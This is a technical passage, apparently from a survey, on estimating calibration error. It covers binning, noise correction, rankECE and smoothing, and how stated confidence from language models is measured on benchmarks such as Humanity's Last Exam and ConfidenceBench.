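Suppose a model answers questions on ten tasks, always with a confidence of 0.8. There are 1,000 questions on each of the first nine tasks, and it gets 82% of them right. The tenth task has 100 questions, and it gets 50% right. The model is slightly underconfident on nine tasks, with an ECE of 0.02 on each, and badly overconfident on the tenth, with an ECE of 0.30. Each task has only one gap, so its L2 distance is the same as its ECE. Here is what different rules make of the ten results:

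| Rule | Result | What it conceals |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all the questions | 0.016 | Opposite errors, and errors on small tasks |
| Mean, weighted by questions | 0.023 | Errors on small tasks |
| Plain mean | 0.048 | Whether one task is very bad or all are mediocre |
| Root mean square | 0.097 | The same, to a lesser extent |
| Contraharmonic mean | 0.195 | Changes in the well-calibrated tasks |
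| Worst case | 0.30 | Everything about the other nine tasks |

Pooling gives the lowest result because the tenth task's error offsets part of the others'. Pooling can also raise the result, when the largest groups have the largest errors. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of software that finds people in infrared drone images, compared averaging over all detections with averaging over images. A few cluttered images, with many detections and above-average errors, raised the average over detections.

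The plain mean is easy to understand and weights every task equally, regardless of how many questions it has. But it would also be 0.048 if the model were off by 0.048 on every task, whereas the root mean square would fall from 0.097 to 0.048. Reporting the root mean square beside the plain mean therefore shows how unevenly the error is spread across tasks. Within one task, L2 is related to ECE in the same way.

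The **contraharmonic mean** is the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the errors. Lane describes it as a way to penalize models with a few badly calibrated classes more severely. But it can improve when the model gets worse. If the error on each of the nine good tasks rose from 0.02 to 0.05, the contraharmonic mean would fall from 0.195 to 0.15, because the tenth task would make up a smaller share of the total error. This makes it a poor target for improving a model.

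The worst gap on any task can't be reduced by making other tasks worse, and it is the most relevant figure for someone who might use the model on any one of them. However, it tends to come from small, noisy tasks. If a perfectly calibrated model answered 100 questions on each of 100 tasks with a confidence of 0.8, chance alone would typically produce a worst gap of about 0.11. The tenth task's gap of 0.30 is six standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance.

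None of these rules can recover an error that was already diluted within each class. In the 100-class example, every class has an ECE of 0.004, so the plain mean, the root mean square, the contraharmonic mean and the worst case are all 0.004.

The maximum mean classwise ECE depends on the number of classes. It is 1 on a yes-or-no task but only 0.02 on a task with 100 classes, so the yes-or-no task would dominate an average of the two. Top-label error and half the sum of the classwise errors avoid this problem because they use the same scale for any number of classes.

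### A procedure

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by combining results last:

1. **Decide which probabilities people will use.** If they will only see the model's first choice and its confidence, top-label calibration is enough. If they will act on less likely classes, as a doctor would, every class that could change a decision needs its own check.
2. **Draw one curve for each class on each task**, with a histogram of the scores. With hundreds of classes, draw the most important ones and those with the largest errors.
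3. **Put ECE and the L2 distance side by side for each curve**, computed from the same bins, and add the mean prediction and the base rate.
4. **Give the number of cases**, including how many belong to the class and how many have a high score for it. A class with 10,000 test images may be the first choice for only 100 of them.
5. **With many classes, add the error above a cutoff**, and state the cutoff and how many probabilities it leaves out.
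6. **Only then compute an aggregate.** State the weights, and report the worst class or task by name next to the average. If there were many to choose from, check the worst one on new data.

For the model with ten tasks, the summary could read, "The mean ECE over the ten tasks is 0.048, and the root mean square is 0.097. The worst result is on task 10, where confidence was 0.80 and accuracy was 0.50 on 100 questions."

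## How bins and sample size distort the estimates

Even a perfectly calibrated model nearly always gets a positive calibration error on a finite test set. If 100 messages each have a 50% chance of being harmful, the number of harmful ones will rarely be exactly 50, so the measured gap will usually be a few points above or below zero. ECE takes the absolute value of the gap and L2 squares it, so random gaps in either direction increase both.

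### How much error chance produces

If a bin holds n cases with probability p, the observed frequency has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. For a calibrated model, this is also the expected squared gap. Suppose a calibrated model gives 1,500 cases scores near 0.5, and these are split into 15 equal-mass bins of 100. The expected squared gap is 0.5 × 0.5/100 = 0.0025 in every bin, so the weighted L2 distance will be estimated at about 0.05 and the ECE at about 0.04, even though the true value of both is zero.

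In the weighted L2 distance, each bin's expected squared gap counts in proportion to the bin's share of the cases:

(n_b / n) × p(1 − p)/n_b = p(1 − p)/n

Bin size cancels out, so each bin adds about the same noise to the squared distance, apart from differences in p. Doubling the number of bins doubles the total noise, and doubling the number of cases halves it.

With the filter's 10,000 messages, this noise is unimportant. A calibrated filter with the same scores would have a measured L2 distance of about 0.008, and the real one has 0.092. With only 200 labeled messages in the same proportions, the top bin would hold two messages. The calibrated filter would then typically get about 0.06 and the real one about 0.11.

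In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues at Google simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences followed those of a 110-layer image classifier. They drew a million samples of 200 cases each and computed the ECE of each sample with the usual 15 equal-width bins. The estimates were systematically far above zero.

Noise also distorts comparisons, because it inflates a low error more than a high one. Suppose a correction reduces a model's true L2 distance from 0.10 to 0.02. With the noise from the 1,500 cases above, the measured values would be about 0.11 and 0.05, so an improvement of 0.08 would look like 0.06. Gruber and Buettner, in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, found that common estimates of these improvements depend heavily on the size of the test set and can be too high or too low.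 They recommend using the Brier score instead. It requires no bins, and its drop equals the drop in the squared L2 distance as long as the correction never gives two different scores the same new value.

### More bins, less cancellation, more noise

Wide bins lower the estimate because opposite errors cancel inside them, while sampling noise raises it. Adding bins reduces the downward bias but increases the upward bias.

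Suppose a model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and its gap rises steadily from −0.15 at a score of 0 to 0.15 at a score of 1. Its true L2 distance is 0.087. With equal-width bins, the typical measured values are:

| Bins | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases | Unlimited cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.078 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 0.091 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| 15 | 0.103 | 0.088 | 0.086 |
| 100 | 0.169 | 0.098 | 0.087 |

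The two biases offset each other at about three bins for 1,000 cases and seven for 10,000. The best number of bins therefore grows with the cube root of the number of cases, a rate that *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* also cites as optimal. The number itself also depends on how steeply the gap changes, which the evaluator is trying to find out.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues measured the calibration error of an 18-layer classifier on the ImageNet training set, using different numbers of bins. For five individual classes of about 1,300 images each, the estimates varied greatly with the number of bins. For all 1.28 million images together, they were fairly stable from 8 bins to 1,024.

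The number of bins also matters when a model uses only a few distinct scores. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of GPT-5.2 on a set of exam questions differed by up to about 13%, in relative terms, between 10 and 20 bins. Most of the model's stated confidences were values like 90, 95 and 100, so a small change in the bin boundaries moved many answers to a different bin at once. Giving each distinct value its own bin avoids this problem.

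Kängsepp and colleagues suggest choosing the number of bins by cross-validation. For each candidate number, the evaluator draws the calibration curve from part of the test set and checks how well it predicts the labels in the rest. A curve drawn with too few bins misses the true shape, while one drawn with too many also fits noise that the other cases don't share. On a synthetic set of 3,000 cases, this method gave 14 bins.

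### Why the unweighted distance suffers most

The unweighted L2 distance multiplies each squared gap by the bin's width, so the number of cases in the bin no longer cancels out. A bin of four cases with p = 0.5 has an expected squared gap of 0.0625 by chance, against 0.00006 for a bin of 4,000. If the bins are equally wide, the smaller one adds a thousand times as much noise. With five bins, the noise from the four-case bin is enough to give a perfectly calibrated model an unweighted distance of about 0.11.

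For a calibrated version of the filter, the unweighted distance would be about 0.025 on 10,000 messages, three times the weighted distance, and about 0.18 on 200 messages.

More data doesn't help if the evaluator uses it all to make narrower bins. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that if the number of cases per bin stays bounded, the expected error of a calibrated model never falls below a fixed "noise floor". In their simulations with 16 cases in every bin, calibrated and miscalibrated models gave such similar results that they were very hard to tell apart, however large the sample.

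### Subtracting the noise

The expected noise has a simple formula, so an evaluator can estimate it and subtract it. Meteorologists proposed this debiased estimator in 2012. If y_b is the observed frequency in bin b, it is

debiased L2² = Σ (n_b / n) × [gap_b² − y_b(1 − y_b)/(n_b − 1)]

The divisor is n_b − 1 because y_b(1 − y_b) is slightly too small on average when computed from a sample, so every bin needs at least two cases.

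For the filter, the correction subtracts only 0.00007 from 0.0085. For the calibrated model with 15 bins of 100, it subtracts about 0.0025, which brings the average estimate to zero. Individual estimates still vary, with a standard deviation of about 0.0009, and around half of them are negative. A negative number has no real square root, so the usual practice is to report 0.

Kumar and colleagues proved that debiasing also reduces the number of cases needed. Their result applies to a model that gives B distinct scores, none of them too rare. To estimate the model's squared calibration error E² to within 50%, the ordinary estimator needs on the order of B/E² cases and the debiased one needs √B/E², ignoring logarithmic factors.

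The difference arises because the ordinary estimator's bias is positive in every bin, so it adds up to about B/n over B bins. The random deviations around that bias are as likely to be negative as positive, so they partly cancel, and their total grows only as √B/n. With 100 distinct scores, the debiased estimator therefore needs about a tenth as many samples as the ordinary one, apart from constants.

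Kumar and colleagues tested debiasing on an image classifier with 10 or 100 bins per class. They treated the calibration error on 7,000 images as the true value, then repeatedly estimated it from smaller samples. The debiased estimates were much closer to that value than the uncorrected ones, especially with few images or many bins.

Debiasing doesn't recover errors that cancel inside a bin, and it applies only to squared gaps. Kumar and colleagues also propose a correction for ECE that worked well in their experiments, but they have no proof for it. The debiasing subtraction works for the unweighted distance if bin widths replace the shares of cases, but a bin of four cases will still make the result erratic.

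### The monotonic sweep

Roelofs and colleagues proposed a way to choose the number of bins automatically, called the monotonic sweep. It assumes that the true calibration curve never falls:

1. Start with two equal-mass bins.
2. Add one bin at a time and recompute the observed frequencies.
3. Stop when the frequency drops from one bin to the next, and use the last number of bins that produced no drop.

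The estimators were compared on simulated test sets, where the true calibration error was known. The simulations used smooth curves fitted to the confidences and accuracy of ten image classifiers. Equal-mass bins gave less bias than equal-width bins for every binned estimator. The average size of the bias was about 30% smaller for the sweep estimator than for the debiased estimator, but the debiased estimator was better for perfectly calibrated models.

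They also tested whether a better estimator leads to a better choice of recalibration method. For each of the ten classifiers, they used each estimator to choose among temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning. Choosing by standard ECE gave the best method for 3 of the 10, about what random guessing would achieve with three options. Choosing by the sweep gave the best method for the same 3 and 4 others, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. The "best" method was itself estimated from fitted curves that never fall, which may have favored the sweep.

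No estimator makes up for a small test set. In simulations with evenly spread scores, Roelofs and colleagues needed more than 10,000 cases to detect a true L2 distance of 0.02 reliably. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only distances above 0.10.

The sweep would work badly for the filter. Suppose harm is equally common among all 9,000 low-scoring messages. With three or more equal-mass bins, at least two contain only those messages, and chance determines which has the higher frequency of harm. The sweep would almost certainly stop at two, three or four bins, giving an L2 distance between 0.04 and 0.054 instead of 0.092. Image classifiers have crowded confidences too, but their accuracy usually keeps rising with confidence, so the sweep can continue to more bins. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the sweep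 for all its calibration measurements.

### Running totals

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues avoid bins by using the plot described earlier, which shows the running total of label minus score, divided by the number of cases. They reduce the plot to a single number, either its largest distance from zero or its range (highest value minus lowest). The range equals the largest absolute value of this total over any interval of scores, so it is the sample version of the cutoff calibration error.

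Both numbers are 0.031 for the filter, because its running total falls from start to finish. For a calibrated filter with the same scores, the range would typically be about 0.003. Whatever the scores, the expected range for a calibrated model is at most about 0.8/√n on a large test set of size n, so it shrinks toward zero as n grows. For the 18-layer classifier on all of ImageNet, both numbers were 0.033, which was 112 times the standard deviation expected from chance.

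Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues conclude that binned errors are "largely unusable". This seems too strong, because their own binned results were stable on the full ImageNet set. Running totals also have a weakness, because errors in neighboring ranges can offset each other. If the gap alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 over ten ranges with equal numbers of cases, ECE is 0.1 but the range of the running total is only 0.01.

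### Smoothing

ECE can jump when scores barely change, which is one reason to replace bins with kernel smoothing. In the earlier example, moving scores from 0.5 to 0.499 and 0.501 raised ECE from 0 to 0.499.

Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, worked out exactly when such jumps can occur. ECE is continuous at a model if and only if it equals the average distance between the model's scores and the true probabilities of individual cases. The earlier two-task model fails this condition because its ECE is 0 but each of its confidences is 0.15 away from the true probability. Raising its confidence on task A from 0.8 to 0.801 would give the two tasks different confidences and raise the ECE to about 0.15. A tiny change to a model can make its ECE much higher, but not much lower.

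Their remedy is to add a little random noise to the model's raw output before computing ECE, which smooths the distribution of scores. They tested it on 1,000 cases with scores just above and below 0.5. As the number of bins went from 1 to 100, the binned ECE alternated between about 0 and 0.5, depending on whether the number was odd or even. The smoothed version stayed near 0 unless the noise was very large. It was stable, but it measured something other than the model's true ECE, which is about 0.5.

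Smooth ECE, by Jarosław Błasiok and Preetum Nakkiran, doesn't require the user to choose a bandwidth. As Lane explains, it smooths label minus score with the reflected bell curve described earlier, and sets the curve's width equal to the resulting error. A wider curve lets more errors cancel, so the error falls as the width grows, and a simple search finds where the two are equal. For the filter that gives scores of 0.499 and 0.501, both are about 0.02.

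Chidambaram and colleagues compared binned ECE with both smoothed versions for image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the values were nearly identical for up to 100 bins. Even a single bin gave about the same result on the CIFAR sets. A single bin measures only the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so these networks' errors must have been almost entirely in one direction. The test sets were also large. The finding may not hold for a model whose errors go in both directions, or for a test set of a few hundred cases.

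### Learning the direction of the error

An evaluator can estimate ECE knowing only which side of the diagonal the curve is on at each score. The estimator in *V-ECE* learns this from the data. It trains a correction model on four fifths of the test set and uses it to predict whether each score in the remaining fifth is too high or too low. It then averages score minus label over that fifth, reversing the sign where the prediction is "too low". It repeats these steps with each fifth held out in turn.

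Binned ECE does much the same thing, but it uses the same cases to choose the sign and to measure the gap, so chance deviations always count as error. An estimate that uses separate cases for the two steps is on average no higher than the true ECE, because choosing the wrong sign can only lower its expected value.

*V-ECE* tested estimators of calibration error on 176 yes-or-no classifiers for tabular data. The test labels were drawn from the probabilities of a model fitted to the classifiers' real outcomes, so the true error was known. Most estimators that reuse the same cases overestimated ECE in 69% to 98% of trials, while versions of the paper's new estimator did so in 13% to 34%. The new estimator's default version typically recovered 84% of the true ECE but only 37% of the true squared L2 distance, which is about 61% of the distance itself.

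The new method helped modestly on yes-or-no tasks. Ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was about as accurate as the default version, and estimators that reuse the same cases ranked models by ECE better. The new method beat the debiased estimator on the squared distance, and its advantage was clearest with more than two classes.

### Multiplying neighbors

In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Anirban Chatterjee and Rina Foygel Barber propose rankECE, an estimate of the squared L2 distance that needs no bins or training. Sort the cases by score, and let Zᵢ and Yᵢ be the score and label of the i-th case. Then

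rankECE = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − Zᵢ)(Yᵢ₊₁ − Zᵢ₊₁)

where the sum runs from i = 1 to n − 1.

Suppose half of the messages with a score of 0.95 are harmful. Label minus score is 0.05 for a harmful message and −0.95 for a harmless one, so the average difference is −0.45 and the true squared gap is 0.2025. Averaging the squared differences gives 0.4525, which is far too high because squaring also squares the noise. Multiplying the differences of two neighboring messages avoids this because their noise is independent, so the product averages (−0.45) × (−0.45) = 0.2025. For a calibrated model, positive and negative products cancel out on average.

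The expected value of rankECE is between 0 and the true squared distance. It can be too low if the gap changes so quickly that neighbors have different gaps. If V is the gap's total variation, the sum of all its rises and falls along the scale, then the expected value is within (V + 1)/n of the true squared distance. The filter's gap rises from almost 0 to 0.45 and levels off, so V is about 0.45 and the bias is at most 0.00015, compared with a squared distance of 0.0085.

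RankECE can detect errors that ordinary bins miss. Chatterjee and Barber give an example in which the gap alternates between 0.2 and −0.2 for 25 full cycles along the scale, so the true L2 distance is 0.2. With ten bins, the binned distance is at most 0.13 even with unlimited data. With 10,000 cases, the expected value of rankECE corresponds to a distance of at least 0.19.

They also tested four sentiment classifiers on samples of 100 to 10,000 Amazon reviews, using a debiased estimate from 50,000 reviews as the truth. On average, rankECE was substantially closer to that estimate than binned estimates were. Ten bins worked well for two classifiers but not for the other two.

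The binned estimates in these comparisons were not corrected for noise, and the debiased estimator would have removed much of their bias. The results are also averages over 100 repetitions, so they show bias but not how much a single estimate varies. For a calibrated model with 1,500 scores near 0.5, rankECE has a standard deviation of about 0.0065, seven times that of the debiased estimator with 15 bins. It varies more because it in effect uses bins of two cases each. On small test sets with a smooth curve, the debiased estimator is the better choice.

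### What no estimator can guarantee

All these methods rely on assumptions, and a theorem shows that they must. Suppose a model's scores can take any value in some interval around c. Chatterjee and Barber, adapting an earlier result, state that for any estimator of the squared L2 distance, there is a data distribution on which its expected value is wrong by at least c(1 − c)/2, or arbitrarily close to that. The bound does not depend on the number of cases.

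As with ECE, a test set with no repeated scores can't show whether outcomes are random or determined by the exact score. If the scores are near 0.5, the squared L2 calibration distance is about 0 when outcomes are random and 0.25 when the score determines them. Any estimate must therefore be off by at least half the difference, 0.125, in one of the two cases.

A limit on total variation rules out the second case, because the gap there would have to jump up and down endlessly. Binning rules it out by assuming that the gap is roughly constant within each bin, and the sweep does so by assuming that the curve never falls. These assumptions are usually reasonable, but the test set can't fully confirm them.

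Both rankECE and the *V-ECE* estimator are on average no higher than the true calibration error, whatever the shape of the curve. A result far above its chance level is therefore strong evidence of miscalibration, but a low result doesn't rule it out, because the method could have missed it. The square root of the Brier score is an upper limit on the true error, although it is usually too high to be useful.

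### Making the number comparable

A calibration error also needs a confidence interval, but bootstrapping, the standard way to get one, can mislead. It draws new test sets from the old one, with replacement, and recomputes the error each time, which adds the sampling noise a second time. For the calibrated model with 15 bins of 100, the measured squared distance is about 0.0025, and the resampled values average about 0.005. Since squared gaps can't be negative, the interval will almost never include the true value of zero.

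Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, build confidence intervals from a debiased estimator. They show that the estimator's error shrinks at different rates for calibrated and miscalibrated models as the sample grows, so their intervals allow for both cases. In their experiments, these intervals were valid and shorter than those from resampling.

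For readers to compare a result with others, a report should state:

- **Bins:** how many, whether equal-width or equal-mass, and how the evaluator chose them. If there are no bins, name the estimator and any correction for noise.
- **Sample size:** the total number of cases and the number in the smallest bin.
- **Norm:** absolute or squared gaps, and whether the result includes the square root.
- **Weighting:** by cases or by width.
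- **Interval:** a confidence interval, together with the value that a calibrated model with the same scores would get. Simulating labels from the scores gives that value.

A report of the filter's result could read: "The L2 calibration distance, weighted by cases and after taking the square root, is 0.092 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.10). We computed it on 10,000 messages in five equal-width bins, the smallest of which holds 100. We chose the bins in advance and did not correct for noise. A calibrated filter with the same scores would get about 0.008 from sampling noise alone."

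## What these measures show about language models' stated confidence

The filter gives every message a score as part of its normal output. A language model produces text, so an evaluator first has to get a probability out of it. Suppose the question is which of four cities is the capital of Australia. There are three common methods:

- **Token probabilities.** A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, called a token. If the letter for Canberra gets 0.7, that is the model's confidence.
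- **A stated percentage.** The evaluator asks how likely the answer is to be right, and the model writes, say, "95%".
- **Agreement among samples.** The evaluator asks the same question 20 times. If 16 of the answers are Canberra, the confidence is 80%.

Token probabilities, repeated sampling and stated percentages can give different confidence values for the same answer, so a calibration error depends on both the model and the method used to get its confidence. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many companies don't give outsiders access to token probabilities. These are also hard to use for long answers, because a model can phrase the same claim in many ways. Sampling requires many runs per question, while a stated percentage requires only one and works with any model.

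GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after its initial training on text, but less so after reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI diagrams reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The initial training rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that comes next. If the model's high probabilities were all somewhat too high, lowering them would improve its training score, so this training tends to remove such errors. Reinforcement learning rewards other things, so it need not preserve calibration.

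### Why stated percentages crowd near the top

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol 41 questions about a set of financial documents, three times each. The model's stated confidence was between 90% and 100% all 123 times.

Some crowding at high confidence is appropriate, because the model got 83% of these answers right and a model that is usually right should usually state high confidence. The rest is overconfidence, and its cause isn't settled.

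One likely cause is the way benchmarks are graded. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a better expected score than abstaining. They use this to explain why models present guesses as confident answers. A similar argument applies to percentages. If a benchmark counts only right answers, a model gets the same score whether it states 60% or 99%, and training for that benchmark does nothing to make the number accurate. A model also produces the percentage as text, so it may write the kind of number that people tend to put next to an answer, which would fit the small set of values that Dai and Wang found models using.

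The wording of the prompt probably also affects the confidence that models state. The prompt in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test explains that 25 means a random guess among four options, and nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stated confidences were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. But Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole scale in response to the same prompt.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known benchmark in which models state their confidence. Its 2,500 very hard academic questions came from nearly 1,000 experts. Models give an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The benchmark's "RMS calibration error" is the weighted L2 calibration distance multiplied by 100.

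The original errors ranged from 73 to 89. GPT-4o had the highest, 89, which is an L2 distance of 0.89, and it answered 2.7% of the questions correctly. Because ECE lies between the square of the L2 distance and the distance itself, GPT-4o's ECE was between 0.79 and 0.89. With so few correct answers, nearly all of that must be overconfidence, so its average stated confidence was between about 76% and 92%.

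The choice of questions exaggerates these errors. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and the organizers rejected any that the models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that went on to human review. A perfectly calibrated model that answered 1,000 questions with 80% confidence would get 800 right. If an evaluator kept only the 200 it got wrong, the model would appear 80% confident and never right. This selection affects the models used for filtering most, but also others that make similar mistakes. The original figures are therefore poor evidence of how overconfident those models were on ordinary questions.

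### When the answer key is wrong

Errors in the answer key also make models look overconfident, because they lower measured accuracy without changing the models' confidence. If the key is wrong on 20% of questions, a calibrated model with a confidence of 90% will match it only 72% of the time, a gap of 18 points, assuming the model never agrees with a wrong key.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the whole exam. They confirmed 668 questions, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. In February 2026 they published results for the original and corrected versions, using only questions without images. "Revised items" are those where they changed the question or the answer:

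| Model | Accuracy, full set (%) | RMS error, full set | Accuracy, revised items (%) | RMS error, revised items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 → 46.8 | 40 → 32 | 20.0 → 50.2 | 59 → 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 → 43.3 | 45 → 36 | 14.4 → 52.5 | 63 → 28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 → 48.2 | 56 → 49 | 19.0 → 48.9 | 74 → 45 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 → 38.2 | 66 → 57 | 14.2 → 48.5 | 79 → 44 |

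(Newer models have since replaced most of these.)

The error fell by about as many points as accuracy rose. For Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy on the revised items rose by 30 points and the error fell by 29. This happens when a model is overconfident by a similar amount on most answers, because its error is then roughly its mean confidence minus its accuracy. The sum of accuracy and error is therefore roughly the model's mean confidence. That sum is between 93 and 97 for Gemini 3 Pro in all four cases and between 77 and 79 for Claude Opus 4.6, so the models' confidence hardly changed when the answer key was revised.

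The same sum helps explain the progress since 2025. It was 92 for GPT-4o, so Gemini 3 Pro's lower error seems to come entirely from getting more questions right, rather than from stating lower confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less accurate than Gemini 3 Pro on both versions of the full set, but its error was 16 or 17 points lower because it stated lower confidences.

The corrections may favor the models somewhat. Zhai and colleagues used repeated disagreement between models and the answer key as one sign that a question needed review. Experts made the final decisions, but this kind of search is better at finding errors in the key that count against models than errors that match a model's mistake.

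### Does calibration error measure hallucination?

Phan and colleagues treat a high calibration error as a sign of hallucination, meaning that a model makes up plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues object that the error can't measure this, and give two extreme cases:

- A model that always answers wrongly and always states a confidence of 0% has a calibration error of 0, although it hallucinates every time.
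- A model that always answers correctly and always states 0% has a calibration error of 100%, although it never hallucinates.

They are right that calibration error doesn't count falsehoods. It measures whether people can trust the stated percentages. The first model's answers are worthless, but anyone who reads the percentages will know that. People who relied on the second model's percentages would throw away its answers, even though all of them are correct. Kalai and colleagues accept that such percentages can be useful, but note that some users ignore warnings, so it may be better to withhold a doubtful answer.

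Accuracy and calibration error together give more information about hallucination than either does alone. GPT-4o was wrong on 97% of the exam's questions, but its average confidence was at least 76%, so it must have given many wrong answers with high confidence.

Kalai and colleagues would rather change how benchmarks score answers. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose 9. With a general threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t), so answering with a probability p of being right has an expected score of

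p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. Under this rule, a model does better if it can identify when it is likely to be wrong, even if it never states a percentage.

### An even shift and a crowded scale

A model can also state the probability that it will succeed at a task it hasn't tried yet. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. They later excluded eight that were already resolved and five with faulty statements. The mean stated probability for the other 87 was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. The model solved nine, and its proofs and counterexamples passed a computer check.

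| Stated probability | Conjectures | Mean | Solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.477 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.568 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.548 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.450 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 |

Khaitan and colleagues report an ECE of 0.513, and the weighted L2 distance calculated from the same bands is 0.517. The two are nearly equal because the gaps are similar in size, apart from the one based on a single conjecture. The gaps are also all positive, so the ECE equals their weighted average. Subtracting 0.51 from every probability would reduce the ECE to about 0.05.

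The unweighted L2 distance is much less stable here. It is 0.61 over the half of the scale that the model used, but it would have been 0.46 if the model had solved the one conjecture it rated at 0.90.

The probabilities were more useful for ranking the conjectures. The C-statistic was 0.71, and the model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 0.75 or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. But with only nine solutions, the C-statistic has a standard error of about 0.1. Five of the nine came from two groups of linked problems, so they provide less evidence than nine independent solutions would.

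The shift of 0.51 may not apply to problems that someone else picks. The model kept only conjectures to which it gave a high chance of success, so it probably selected those whose chances it had overestimated. The study also didn't fix the amount of effort per problem, so it isn't entirely clear what event the probabilities referred to.

GPT-5.6-sol, from the same family, had a different problem on Sánchez's financial questions. Its stated confidences averaged 98.5%, and it was right 82.9% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered the same questions and spread its confidences more widely. Its ECE and L2 distance below, like those of GPT-5.6-sol, come from the published confidence bands:

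| Model and task | Mean stated confidence | Share right or solved | ECE | Weighted L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, conjectures | 0.617 | 0.103 | 0.513 | 0.517 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, financial questions | 0.985 | 0.829 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| Fable 5, financial questions | 0.918 | 0.894 | 0.045 | 0.103 |

GPT-5.6-sol's calibration curve is a single point, so the two measures are equal. They correctly show that a confidence of about 98% is too high, but the test gives no evidence about how often the model would be right when it states 60% or 80%. In a harder version, where the model also had to search through irrelevant documents, it gave five answers a confidence below 90%, and only one was right. The model may therefore be overconfident at lower stated confidences too, but five answers are too few to draw a curve.

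For Fable 5, the L2 distance is more than twice the ECE, which shows that its calibration error is uneven across confidence levels. The model was almost perfectly calibrated on the 97 answers in which it had at least 90% confidence. Most of the ECE comes from 20 answers that had an average confidence of 86% but an accuracy of 65%. A single correct answer with 40% confidence accounts for more than a quarter of the squared L2 distance.

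The scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues shows why the spread matters. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, Fable 5 would score −7 if it answered everything, with 110 right and 13 wrong. If it withheld every answer with a stated confidence below 90%, it would have 92 right and 5 wrong, for a score of 47. GPT-5.6-sol would score −87 either way, because that threshold wouldn't remove any of its 21 wrong answers.

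The samples are small, and the 123 answers aren't independent because they come from only 41 questions. The results also depend on an automatic grader whose reliability Sánchez questions. In the harder version, 72% of the six tested models' wrong answers were given with at least 80% confidence, but this fell to about 50% after a provisional regrading. As with Humanity's Last Exam, some of the apparent overconfidence came from grading errors.

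### Results by type of question

ConfidenceBench, the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, separates four reasons for being unsure. It has 50 multiple-choice questions of each type:

- **Mathematics**, where one slip in a long calculation gives a plausible wrong answer.
- **Spatial reasoning**, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it.
- **Word lookup**, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a *Harry Potter* book.
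- **Unknowable questions**, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

Fifteen models answered all 200 questions three times. One human volunteer answered them once, with internet access and a minute per question.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
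| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models did worse than that, although all of them were right more than half the time.

Most models did well on the mathematics questions and were well calibrated on them. Flash-Lite was the exception, and it was severely overconfident on the spatial and word-lookup questions. On unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to state 25% confidence but were right considerably more often than that, so they were underconfident. The options may have contained clues, since a kiosk is more likely to be some colors than others. If so, the models used those clues to choose an answer but not to set their confidence.

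Pooling different types of question probably caused little cancellation between overconfidence and underconfidence here. The two can cancel only within a bin, and answers with a confidence near 25% fall into different bins from answers above 80%.

Flash-Lite's calibration curve is nearly flat, so its answers were about equally likely to be right whatever confidence it stated. Subtracting a constant from these percentages wouldn't make them informative, though it would work well for the conjecture forecasts.

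The small differences at the top of the table mean little. A perfectly calibrated person who spread 200 answers evenly over the test's ten bins would typically get an ECE of about 0.07 by chance alone. This chance level is lower when the answers are concentrated in fewer bins, but the ECEs of Opus 4.6 and the volunteer are still too small to rank the two reliably.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

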